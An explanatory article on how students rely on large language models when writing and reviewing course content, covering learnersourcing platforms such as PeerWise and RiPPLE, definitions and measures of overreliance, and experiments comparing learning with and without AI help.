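# Student overreliance on large language models when creating and grading course content

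## What do students create for their courses, and how did language models enter the work?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large amounts of text that write and answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Students use these programs for much of their course writing, and some of that use is helpful, as when a student asks for a clearer explanation of a lecture. Overreliance begins when a student has a model do the work that the task was meant to make the student do, or accepts the model's output without the checking the task needs. Teachers worry about the effect on learning and about the content itself, because other students sometimes study from it.

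The most familiar kinds of student work are essays, lab reports and short written answers. Usually only the teacher who grades the work reads it, so a mistake loses the student some marks and affects no one else. Students also make and check learning material that other students then use, a practice called learnersourcing. The name adapts "crowdsourcing", in which many people each contribute a small piece to a shared product, as Wikipedia's editors do. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (Khosravi, Denny and colleagues, 2023) lists programming exercises, hints for engineering problems, step labels for instructional videos, explanations of common misconceptions and improvements to a course textbook. Multiple-choice questions are by far the most common type. Students know the format well, and having them write practice questions leaves the core teaching material to experts.

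### How a student's question reaches the class

Suppose a first-year physics student has to write a multiple-choice question for course credit. *RiPPLE* (Khosravi, Kitto and Williams, 2019) breaks the job into five parts: write the body of the question, tag it with a topic from the teacher's list, write the possible answers, mark the correct one, and explain the solution.

The student picks the topic of falling bodies. The stem, or question text, might be: "A 2 kg ball falls from rest through 5 metres. Ignoring air resistance and taking g as 10 m/s², how fast is it moving when it lands?" The key, or correct answer, is 10 m/s, since the square of the speed equals 2 × 10 × 5, or 100. The student then needs distractors, or wrong options. A good distractor is an answer that a classmate would reach by a believable mistake, because nobody would choose a random number. Forgetting to take the square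 root gives 100 m/s. Leaving out the factor of 2 gives about 7 m/s. Including the mass, which doesn't affect the speed, gives about 14 m/s. To write these options, the student has to work out how other people misunderstand the topic, which takes more thought than solving the problem. Finally, the student writes an explanation, which should show the method and ideally explain why each distractor is wrong.

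Teachers and researchers often describe how demanding a question is with Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals. The revised version has six levels, from lowest to highest: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The falling-ball question is at the third level, applying, because it asks for a calculation on a single topic. A question asking only for the formula would be at the first. Writing any decent question, with its explanation, is itself a task near the top of the ranking.

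Platforms handle student-written questions differently. The best known is PeerWise, a free website that the computer scientist Paul Denny developed in 2007, according to the University of Auckland's *Students using PeerWise Live to create learning resources*. By 2023, students at some 3,000 institutions had published about seven million questions on it. The whole course can see a question as soon as its author publishes it. Classmates see the author's explanation and a chart of everyone else's choices only after they answer. They can then rate the question's difficulty and quality, comment on it, or flag it for the teacher. If most of the class picks an option other than the author's, the site alerts the next person to the disagreement. Authors are anonymous to one another, and teachers mostly don't intervene, though they can edit or delete questions.

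RiPPLE, a platform from the University of Queensland, releases questions only after they are approved. The 2019 version let teachers approve questions themselves or have students do it. In the system that Khosravi and colleagues described in 2023, several classmates review each new question against a rubric, a list of criteria that includes correctness and fit with the course. They rate their confidence and give written reasons, and the software combines their verdicts into a decision to approve the question or send it back. RiPPLE also recommends approved questions to each student based on which topics the student has mastered. By 2023, more than 30,000 students had made over 80,000 resources on it and written over 300,000 reviews.

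On PeerWise, a question with a wrong answer key reaches classmates at once and the class has to correct it in public, whereas careful reviewers on RiPPLE should catch the error before the question reaches the class.

### Why teachers set such work

A large bank of practice questions is useful, and teachers rarely have time to write one. The main argument for having students write questions, though, is the benefit to the students themselves. Psychologists have long known of the generation effect: people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. In a typical experiment, participants read some word pairs, such as "hot–cold", and complete others, such as "hot–c___". Later they recall more of the words they had to supply. *The generation effect* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2007) pooled 86 studies and put the average advantage over reading at 0.40 standard deviations (SD),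 a unit for comparing effects across studies. An effect of 0.2 SD is usually called small and 0.5 medium. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) drew on 126 articles to weigh competing explanations of the effect.

Writing a physics question is very different from completing a word, but other studies have found the effect with more complex material. Writing questions also makes students explain a solution to themselves, which itself helps them learn. *Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository* (Bates, Galloway and colleagues, 2013) supports the practice by citing an early study in which students who wrote questions did better on later tests than students who did not, whether the questions were essay or multiple-choice.

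Students who review a classmate's explanation have to decide whether it is right and say why. This gives them practice in judging quality, which most course tasks leave to the teacher. They also tend to understand the content better and give more constructive feedback.

In *Student-generated content*, Hardy, Bates and colleagues (2014) found a modest positive correlation between PeerWise activity and exam performance in five large science modules at three British universities, after controlling for students' prior ability. A later analysis by Kay, Hardy and Galloway, covering 3,000 students in 18 courses, also found a positive association. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and those for PeerWise tend to be low. Among medical students at Cardiff, Walsh et al. (2017) found a correlation of 0.24 between the number of questions a student wrote and the student's exam marks, compared with 0.15 for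 comments and 0.13 for questions answered. They noted that students who write many questions may simply work harder. Controlling for prior ability does not rule this out, since equally able students can differ a good deal in how hard they work.

It is also unclear how much of any benefit comes from writing the questions. Guilding, Atkinson and Field, in *Answering questions in a co-created formative exam question bank*, attribute the gain in exam performance to answering questions, though the students in the study felt that writing and discussing them helped too. In the RiPPLE pilot, which took place in an introductory course with 453 students, the group using the platform had mid-semester scores about 8 percentage points (0.54 SD) higher than the group without it, but the platform combines writing, reviewing and adaptive practice. The case for making students write questions therefore rests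 mainly on laboratory work. The course data are consistent with a benefit from writing but cannot prove it.

### How good student content was before language models

Complaints about content written with a model should be judged against what students wrote without one. That work always had faults, but it was better than many teachers feared.

Bates and colleagues examined 602 student-written questions from first-year physics courses at Edinburgh in 2010 and 2011. To count as high quality, a question had to be clear, probably correct and not obviously plagiarised, test more than recall, offer at least two plausible wrong answers and come with an adequate explanation. Three-quarters met this standard. The most common failing, found in one question in five, was having fewer than two plausible wrong answers. Only 5% of questions were wrong or seriously flawed, and in more than half of those cases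 other students had already spotted the mistake. About 1% were obvious copies, mostly of questions already in the question bank or elsewhere in the course. The researchers also searched online for a sample of the question stems and found none copied from the internet.

Galloway and Burns (2014), in *Doing it for themselves*, applied nearly the same criteria to 420 chemistry questions written by students at Nottingham. Of these, 86% passed, 4% had a wrong answer, and none was obviously plagiarised, though staff did not moderate the bank. Quality was much the same whether the student who wrote the question had done well or badly on an earlier class test. Purchase, Hamer and colleagues (2010), in *The quality of a PeerWise MCQ repository*, likewise judged the bank from a large first-year programming class good overall, with a few minor deficiencies.

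Recall-only questions were the more common weakness, at least in some subjects. Bottomley and Denny's 2011 study of 107 second-year biomedical students, which both the physics and the chemistry researchers use as a comparison, found that about 90% of the questions were at the lowest two levels of Bloom's taxonomy and more than half were at the very lowest, though over 90% were correct. Bates and colleagues suspect that preparation explains the gap between these results and those of their physics students, who had spent 90 minutes in class learning the parts of a question, studying a demanding example and writing one in a group. The earlier studies describe no comparable training. This is a reasonable guess, but Bates and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and physics may lend itself to calculation more than biochemistry does. Instructors also wrote mostly low-level questions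 in an American study, which placed 93% of 9,713 test questions by 50 biology instructors at the same two levels.

The clear strength of student-written questions was their fit with the course. Cardiff's medical students told Walsh et al. that they preferred the PeerWise bank to commercial ones because the students who wrote it had taken the same classes and knew what was relevant. They were less sure about its accuracy, and one said that "you can't always trust the answer". Of the 300 most-answered questions, only two failed the medical school's threshold for telling strong students from weak ones. But the most popular questions may not represent all 4,671 in the bank, and a question can meet that threshold and still be badly written. About a fifth of the students wrote 90% of the questions.

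Reviews were the weaker half of the system. Khosravi and colleagues examined more than 40,000 reviews that students had written under RiPPLE's first rubric. Over half gave the highest possible rating, and the average comment was eight words long. A rewritten rubric that asked reviewers to justify their decision lowered the most common rating by one step and lengthened the average comment to 13 words. Training tips, a checklist and an automatic check on feedback raised the average to 25. Longer comments are not necessarily better, and many remained generic.

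The evidence is mixed on how well students' ratings agreed with those of experts. *Can We Trust AI-Generated Educational Content?* (2023) notes that an earlier study on RiPPLE found a strong correlation, though students varied in how well they could judge. At Nottingham the correlation was only 0.28, partly because the students gave one overall score while the experts added up scores on six criteria.

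### How language models entered

The physics students typically needed one to two hours to write, solve and polish a single question, for an assignment worth 2–3% of the course grade. Some classes wrote far more questions than required. At Nottingham, 163 students had to submit one question each, and together they submitted 540. But in a large online course where writing questions was optional, fewer than 10% of learners wrote any.

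*Robosourcing Educational Resources* (Denny, Sarsa and colleagues, 2022) proposed having a model draft exercises. In "robosourcing", a student gives the model an example exercise and a few keywords, the model produces new exercises, and the student discards the bad ones, edits the rest and adds them to the shared bank. In the paper's illustration, OpenAI's Codex, a model built for writing code, was given a programming exercise about the price of doughnuts and the keywords "basketball", "function", "list" and "for loop". It produced an exercise about adding up a team's rebounds, with a working solution.

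The researchers had Codex write 240 programming exercises and judged a random 120 by hand to see whether the drafts were good enough. Three-quarters were sensible, 82% did not turn up in a web search, and 77% had a sample solution that matched the problem. Exercises most often failed because the problem could not be solved as stated, for example one that asked for the tax but never gave the price. The automatic tests that Codex wrote for its own exercises were much worse. Of the 165 exercises that had both a solution and tests, only 51 passed. The others often failed because the solution printed a value that the test expected it to return, a mistake beginners also make. The researchers estimated that about a third of the exercises were ready to use in teaching.

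Far stronger models have since replaced Codex, so those figures no longer indicate what a model can do. They do explain why the plan looked sensible in 2022, when students still had to repair the drafts. The researchers welcomed the move from creating to evaluating, which they thought was closer to how professionals work, and expected it to help with both low motivation and low quality. They also foresaw that familiarity with the tools might encourage plagiarism. But the test measured only the drafts and involved no students, so it could not show whether someone who edits a model's question learns as much as someone who writes one. The generation effect gives some reason to doubt it.

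ChatGPT's public release in November 2022 then gave students a general-purpose model, with no teacher or platform to decide which part of the task it should do. The following year, Khosravi and colleagues proposed a narrower role for a model on PeerWise, in which a student would write the stem and the key and the model would suggest possible distractors. They tried this with GPT-4 on a psychology question that students had already answered. One of its three suggestions, "habituation", matched the most popular wrong option, which more than 20% of students had chosen, although GPT-4 had not seen the original options. This is a neat demonstration, but it is a single example. The proposal also gives the model the step that the 2019 paper on RiPPLE had identified as valuable, because writing distractors makes students analyse their classmates' misconceptions. Whether students still do that analysis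 depends on whether they compare the suggestions with the mistakes that people in the course really make or simply paste them in.

Much of the later debate goes back to a warning in the same 2023 paper that careless use of AI assistance may lead to "overdependence", with students relying excessively on LLMs to create and evaluate content for them. According to the paper, the result could be "content lacking originality, not aligning with course material, or simply being factually incorrect". As a remedy, it called for research on interfaces and supports that would help students contribute more effectively.

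This was a forecast, made in a few sentences of a section on challenges and hedged with "may", "might" and "could". It was not based on any experiment or on observation of students using a model. Some of it was far from obvious at the time. About one in twenty student questions was already wrong, and many tested only recall, so a model could in principle have improved on them. The forecast was more plausible for originality and fit with the course, where unaided students had done well.

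## When does using a language model become overreliance?

Khosravi and colleagues warned in 2023 of students relying excessively on LLMs, which leaves open how much reliance is too much. How often a student uses a model does not settle the question. One student may ask a model every evening to explain a hard step from the lecture and then solve the set problems alone. Another may use a model once a year, to write a whole lab report the night before the deadline. Only the second student has skipped the work that the assignment was for.

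Researchers treat reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people can rely on a system they don't trust because it saves time or effort. A student may distrust ChatGPT's account of a poem and still paste it into an essay that is due in an hour. Relying too little is also a mistake, as when a student ignores a correct explanation and gets the problem wrong. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

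### Accepting wrong advice

The usual definition of overreliance comes from research on decision-making. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses nearly the same words and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

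Most experiments deal only with wrong output, because it is easy to score. In a typical design, a person answers a question, sees the system's advice and may then change the answer. Researchers count how often people switch, or measure how far they move towards the advice. If a student guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, the model puts it at 20,000 and the student settles on 15,000, the "weight of advice" is 0.5, because the student moved halfway. Moving towards advice that the researchers know to be wrong counts as overreliance.

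Students who are still learning a topic often have no first answer to change, so *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance without one. In autumn 2023, the researchers brought ChatGPT, running GPT-4, into study sessions at an American university for courses ranging from mathematics to public health. For 30 minutes, it replaced the fellow students who normally helped with quiz problems. For each of 315 conversations with 182 students, the researchers recorded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right. Teaching assistants graded the final answers. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the other three measures and agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time.

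Students ignored ChatGPT's correct and relevant advice and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations, but followed wrong advice and got it wrong in only 13. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much, but students had few chances to do so, since ChatGPT was wrong in just 56 conversations. Students followed it in 30 of those 56 (54%), and in 17 of the 30 they still reached the right answer. When ChatGPT was right and on topic, they followed it in 131 of 212 conversations (62%). They followed bad advice at almost the same rate as good advice, which suggests that many could not tell the two apart. The numbers are small, though, and the "wrong" group includes conversations in which ChatGPT contradicted itself, so a student could have followed the correct half.

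The most common outcome, in 66 conversations, was that students followed correct advice and still got the problem wrong. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, received it, and then apparently entered the temperature in Celsius instead of kelvin. The student made this mistake because they did not understand the formula, not because they trusted the model too much or too little.

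### Handing over the work

An essay has no single right answer to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues note that, over a long conversation, a writer may keep a model's general argument, reject one of its claims and reword the rest. Researchers who study writing therefore look at which parts of the work the student hands over to the model, such as finding ideas, planning the argument, writing sentences or checking facts. This approach emphasizes the other half of the standard definition of overreliance, which is delegating when that is undesirable.

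Whether relying on a model is undesirable depends on what the task is for. A student who has a model correct the spelling in a chemistry report loses little, but a student who does the same in a spelling test hands over the entire task. Overreliance in coursework therefore depends on both which work the student hands over and whether the student checks the result.

As models make fewer mistakes, students have fewer wrong answers to accept, so the kind of overreliance that experiments usually count can fall even while students hand over more of their work. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the remaining errors become harder to spot because the text around them is more convincing. They also describe overreliance as typically unintentional. That description fits a doctor who misses a mistake better than a student who deliberately pastes in an essay prompt.

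### Three students, one biology question

Suppose a biology teacher asks students to write a multiple-choice question for the class's question bank, with wrong options based on real misunderstandings. Ana, Ben and Chloe all submit the same question, which asks what happens to a red blood cell in pure water. The correct answer is that the cell swells and may burst because water enters it by osmosis. The wrong options are that it shrinks because water leaves, that it shrinks because its salts leak out, and that it stays the same because the membrane keeps water out.

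Ana pasted the teacher's instructions into a model and submitted the output without reading it. Ben also started from a model's question, but he checked the answer key against his lecture notes and replaced one distractor with a mistake his lab partner had made. Chloe wrote her question alone and asked a model to criticise it. The feedback was that nobody would choose one of her distractors, so she thought of a better one.

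If overreliance means accepting wrong advice, none of them overrelied, because the question is correct. By Zheng and colleagues' four judgements, Ana would count as relying appropriately, although they meant that label for students who got help and set copying aside. If the model had marked the wrong option as the key, Ana would have overrelied by doing the same thing. Chloe would also have overrelied, despite writing every word herself, if the model had wrongly told her that red blood cells have a wall that stops them bursting and she had changed her key to match.

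If overreliance means handing over the work, Ana overrelied no matter how good the question is, and Chloe did not. Ben is harder to judge. If the teacher wanted students to practise checking and improving questions, he did the work. If the teacher wanted them to figure out how classmates misunderstand osmosis, he did that for only one distractor and left the other two to the model, so he partly overrelied.

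A teacher who sees only the finished question cannot tell the three students apart. *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, starts from this problem and introduces a platform for replaying how students wrote with ChatGPT.

### Dependence and cheating

One pasted question does not make Ana dependent on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern of letting a model replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Ana may be able to write questions but have run out of time. Another student might be unable to start any question without a model, yet check each draft carefully enough to catch every error. That student is dependent despite never accepting wrong advice, and only a test without the model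 would show how much the student can do alone.

Dependence on a tool is not always a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that it may matter little if calculators make people slower at mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about LLMs because students can use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, skills that people also need to notice when a model is wrong.

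Cheating means breaking a course's rules, which differ between courses. Ana overrelied without cheating if her teacher allowed students to submit a model's draft, while Chloe cheated without overrelying if the teacher banned AI altogether. *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the Office for Students, England's university regulator, sees undeclared use as a threat to confidence in academic standards. That concern is about honesty, and it would remain even if every student learned as much as before.

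Students also disagree about what is acceptable. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) asked British undergraduates which uses of AI they considered acceptable for assessed work. The most widely accepted use was having an AI assistant explain concepts, but only 58% considered it acceptable. Putting AI-generated text directly into the work was acceptable to 15%.

### The Generative AI Reliance Types Scale

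Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, developed a questionnaire on how students hand over parts of their writing. Students rate 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The questionnaire is based on four types of reliance, which differ in how much of the planning and judging the writer keeps and how much of the writing goes to the model.

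| Type | What the student does | Example statement, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plans when to use the model and checks what it produces | I check facts in AI text against authoritative sources |
| Instrumental | Hands over limited jobs and keeps the main thinking | I use AI to rephrase complex sentences |
| Dependent | Hands over most of the work and accepts the output | I accept AI output by default, even when I could write the section |
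| Dialogic | Develops ideas in a back-and-forth conversation | I use AI as a brainstorming partner |

On this task, Ana's use was dependent, Ben's mainly strategic and Chloe's closest to dialogic.

Hossain and Nawmi wrote 25 statements based on existing theories of writing and learning, then cut the list to 20 with help from three faculty members. They surveyed 382 undergraduates at a public university in the eastern United States and interviewed 14 of them. They used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the survey answers grouped together as the theory predicted. The four types did not fit the answers well, but a five-group version that split strategic reliance into planning and checking fit acceptably. Students reported checking much more than planning, with average scores of 5.11 and 3.54. The scale worked the same way for men and women, for first-generation students and others,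 and for science and non-science majors, so researchers can compare these groups' average scores.

Scores for checking and for dependent reliance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09. Hossain and Nawmi take this as evidence that the two are opposites, but in that case students who check more should have clearly lower dependent scores. A correlation near zero fits better with students who do both, depending on the task, or who overstate how much they check.

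All 14 interviewed students described several types of reliance in their own work, so a student's scores are a profile and do not put the student in a category. Seven described handing over most of their work, but only in the past. One had stopped after realising that "I wasn't learning anything". The seven may have moved on, or they may not want to admit what they still do, which raises doubts about the dependent scores. Dependent reliance was the highest score for only 17 of the 382 students, but this does not show how many overrely, because the scale has no cut-off and students may under-report.

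The scale has other limits. Hossain and Nawmi had no chat logs or independent measure of writing quality to compare with the answers. Students with high dependent scores said they felt capable when writing with AI, but this does not show how well they write. One interviewee used AI sparingly out of fear after a disputed accusation of misconduct, which the questionnaire could record as careful planning. Although Hossain and Nawmi treat dependence as a lasting trait that needs a separate measure, one of the four dependent statements is about feeling uneasy when starting a task without AI, which sounds a lot like that trait.

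The most serious gap for teachers is that the scale's statements leave out the purpose of the assignment. Having a model write an outline counts as instrumental use, as does having it rephrase sentences. But in a course that sets essays to teach students how to structure an argument, the outline is the main thing to learn. Hossain and Nawmi intend the scale to help teachers support students and warn against using it to look for misconduct.

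### Ways of measuring overreliance

Questionnaires are cheap and can cover every course and tool a student uses. But students may not answer honestly, and they cannot report errors they failed to notice, so a questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether they accepted wrong output.

Chat logs record what students asked for but not what they did with the reply, and a log from one tool misses their use of others. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) ran into the first problem in *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* when they sorted students' prompts by purpose. They would classify a request to explain an article's main concepts as a request for understanding, even though the student might copy the explanation straight into a paper.

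Editing records fill part of this gap because they show typing, pasting and deleting. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined such records with planted errors. The researchers gave 77 participants a version of GPT-4 instructed to give false information and defend it when challenged. Participants ranked survival equipment for the moon and the desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors for the summary and counted how many ended up in each participant's text. They planted 20 for the trip.

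In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes edited the pasted text, and were more likely to read the task carefully before turning to the model. Hesitating did not always help, since some people in the equipment task paused before asking the model and then adopted its answer anyway.

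These patterns are correlations, and some are based on fewer than ten people. The study's set-up also encouraged reliance, since participants had to use the model, had 15 minutes for each task, and knew they might lose some of their pay if they did not take part seriously. In ordinary coursework, a pause could mean careful reading or a break. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much a student changes a model's text, but this is also ambiguous, because someone who rewords every sentence without thinking will look more independent than someone who checks a good paragraph and leaves it alone.

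Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its results, so that a person overrelies when relying on the model does not lead to the outcome they wanted. In education, the judgment then depends on which outcome counts. Ana wanted credit for a question and got it. If the outcome is that she understands osmosis better, someone has to test her later without the model. Of these methods, only unaided tests measure learning directly, but they detect harm only after it has happened. Without a comparison group, a low score might come from poor teaching or a hard test. Even with one, the tests cannot show which part of a student's use did the harm unless researchers vary that part on purpose.

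### How common is it?

Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, and found that 94% had used AI for assessed work. The figure was 53% in late 2023 and 88% in the next survey, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025).

This figure doesn't measure overreliance, because the question asked which uses students had "ever done", so a single request in the first year counts as much as daily use. The most common use was having concepts explained, at 61%, followed by summarising an article, at 49%. A quarter had edited AI-generated text before including it in their work, and 12% had included it directly, up from 3% two years earlier. The 12% comes closest to what Ana did, but it includes students whose teachers allowed or required it and students who pasted in one harmless sentence.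 It also leaves out students who had a model find the argument and then wrote it up in their own words.

Madsen Hardy and colleagues studied students' use of ChatGPT in more detail in six introductory writing classes at Boston University. Students had free access to ChatGPT Plus, received lessons in using it and could submit work that was up to half AI-written. Of the 290 prompts that students shared, 18.6% asked for original text, 24.5% for revisions and 23.8% for help with understanding. The rest were about planning, finding sources and getting feedback.

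However, the 18.6% is a share of prompts, not of students or work. A student who asks once for a complete essay and then sends nine requests to polish it has asked for original text in only 10% of prompts. Also, only 34 of the 89 students in these classes shared their logs, and those who relied on ChatGPT most may have been the least willing to share them.

Students marked AI-written text in blue, on their honour, and it made up 8.2% of the words in 50 finished papers, far below the permitted 50%. About half of the students included none. This suggests that students who are free to use a model, and have been taught how, may use it sparingly. But about half of the AI-written passages contained discussion, analysis or synthesis, which is often where teachers most want students to do their own thinking.

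## What can students do once the AI help is removed?

Tests taken without AI can show whether students learn anything from work they share with a model or hand over to it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) separates doing a task well with AI from gaining lasting knowledge or skill.

A study can show that AI help harmed students only by comparing their scores after they lose it with those of similar students who never used it. If students who lose the AI do worse than students who keep it, the AI raises scores while it is available, but the students who lost it might have done just as badly if they had never had it.

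### Peer reviews after the prompts stop

*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) compared students who lost their AI help with students who kept it. The experiment involved 1,625 students in 10 courses on RiPPLE, where students review one another's practice material. It ran in the second semester of 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release.

The AI was a set of automated writing checks, not an LLM. It used fixed rules to look for suggestions in a review, measured similarity in meaning, and compared each comment with the reviewer's earlier ones. If a review seemed too thin or too general, the software prompted the student to improve it, but the student still had to do the writing.

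Every student received these prompts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided the students into four groups for another four weeks. One group kept the prompts, one lost them, one got a checklist for monitoring their own reviews instead, and one got both.

In the second period, the students wrote 11,243 reviews. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, those who had lost the prompts wrote much poorer reviews than those who kept them. Their reviews were shorter, less relevant to the material and more like the same student's earlier ones, and more of them needed revision. The students did not spend significantly less time on each review, so a sharp drop in effort is an unlikely explanation.

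The checklist was at best a partial substitute for the prompts. Darvishi and colleagues conclude that it could help make up for their removal but was less effective. PsyPost, however, describes the checklist group's reviews as similarly poor to those of students with no support. Students with both the prompts and the checklist wrote the best reviews on average, but their lead over students with prompts alone was small enough to be due to chance.

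Darvishi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that students relied on the prompts instead of learning from them. If four weeks of prompts had taught students to write specific, relevant comments, they should have kept doing so without them. But every student had the prompts at first, so the experiment can't show whether the students who lost them wrote better or worse reviews than they would have if they had never had them. Some of the measures also favour the group that kept the prompts. For example, the software warned students who were repeating themselves, and similarity to earlier comments was one of the measures of quality.

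### Studying a new topic with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) made the comparison for LLMs that was missing on RiPPLE. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, telling them only that it was a study on learning. Each student had to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most knew little about their topic and got only 30% of the opening multiple-choice questions right.

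The students then had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. All could read an introductory article and search the internet. In randomly chosen rooms they could also use generative AI, and a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o was already open on each computer. In the other rooms, AI was banned and proctors watched for its use.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered five new questions without AI, notes or the internet. About a week later, 205 of the students returned to answer ten more questions and write a 20-minute essay on a related prompt, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

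Students with access to AI did better every time:

| Measure | Students without AI | Gain with access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% correct | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) |
| First essay, written with AI available | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 points (0.34 SD) |
| Essay a week later, written without AI | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 points (0.24 SD) |

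The first essay is a poor measure of learning because ChatGPT wrote some of it. A detector classed 22 percentage points more of the text as AI-written than in the group without AI. The second essay is a better measure because students had only their own knowledge to draw on. Their largest advantage was in using evidence and examples.

These gains are averages over everyone with access to ChatGPT, including the roughly 30% who did not use it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that using it raised the immediate test score by 0.41 SD.

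The immediate gain may be too high because some students broke the rules on that test, and more of them were in the AI group. Without the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but those results are less certain. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about 7 times in 100 on the test and 8 times in 100 on the essay, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. Both gaps are in the same direction, which helps a little, though they come from the same students.

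Other experiments support this result. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised ones in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. But many studies in this field test tutoring systems that hold back answers or guide students through a task, so the average does not show the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

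Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. Students with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task more. They also knew more than the other group, but did not feel that they knew more.

### Tutor or ghostwriter?

A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted students by what they had asked for. Of those who used ChatGPT, 61% used it as a tutor, mainly to explain concepts, which Contractor and Reyes call "augmentation". Another 9% had it write for them ("automation"), 27% did both, and the rest asked about unrelated things. The gains in this table are differences from the students without AI, in SD:

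| Use of ChatGPT | AI-written share of first essay | First essay | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 21% | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 57% | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To write for them | 86% | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later they were slightly behind students who had never had AI. Students who used it as a tutor handed in ordinary first essays but were ahead a week later. Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a model of how students divide their effort, in which AI increases learning when it explains and reduces learning when it does the writing.

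This is weaker evidence than the comparison between rooms. Access to ChatGPT was assigned at random, so the two groups were alike on average in ability, interest in the topic and everything else. But students with access chose whether to have it write the essay. Those who did may have been bored by carbon capture, tired, or unsure of their writing, and such students would probably have remembered less a week later even without AI. The group without AI must have included similar students, but there are no chat logs to identify them, so the comparison is between a handful of students who may have been less interested and a full mixture of students.

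About 70 students used the ChatGPT account, so 9% is only about six people. Their shortfalls a week later are small and uncertain, and chance could easily account for the gap on the test. Their essay scores fell from 1.50 SD above the comparison group to 0.14 SD below it, mostly because ChatGPT wrote the first essay. The fall does not mean that the students lost knowledge they once had.

The results of students who used ChatGPT both to draft and as a tutor suggest that AI drafting is not always harmful. ChatGPT wrote much of their first essays, yet they scored highest on the immediate test, 0.58 SD above students without AI, and a week later they did about as well as those who used it only as a tutor. They may have been keen students who made the most of every tool. Or perhaps having a model write some of the text does little damage if the student also asks it questions and reads the answers.

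Experiments that assign students to different ways of using the same tool avoid self-selection. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them students did better on later tests when the researchers steered them away from simply getting answers. One of the four is Bastani et al.'s trial in Turkish high-school mathematics, in which a tutoring version of GPT-4 withheld solutions. In one of the two exceptions, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. Overall, these results support the idea that how students use AI affects what they learn, which the evidence from the six Middlebury students could not establish.

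### Better essays, no more knowledge

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that students who revised with ChatGPT also wrote better essays, but did not learn more. In summer 2023, 117 university students who spoke English as a second language spent two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay on education in 2035, then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise with ChatGPT running GPT-4, a human writing expert over live chat, a set of writing-feedback tools, or no extra help. They set up ChatGPT to give advice rather than write the essay.

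Students who used ChatGPT improved their essays by about two points more than any other group, including the group with the expert. Within a day, everyone retook a ten-question test on AI in education from the start of the study and took another on AI in healthcare, which measured whether they could apply what they had learned to a new area. The four groups did not differ significantly on either test.

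Part of the improvement may have come from text ChatGPT wrote. The researchers saw some students copy its example sentences into their essays, despite the restriction, to match the scoring criteria, which everyone could read.

The lack of a gain in knowledge does not show that ChatGPT did harm. All the students had read the same material for two hours before ChatGPT was introduced, so an hour of revision could teach them little more. Help from the human expert did not raise test scores either. The experiment also had only 25 to 35 students in each group, so it would usually have missed a gain as small as the 0.28 SD at Middlebury, and the two results do not contradict each other.

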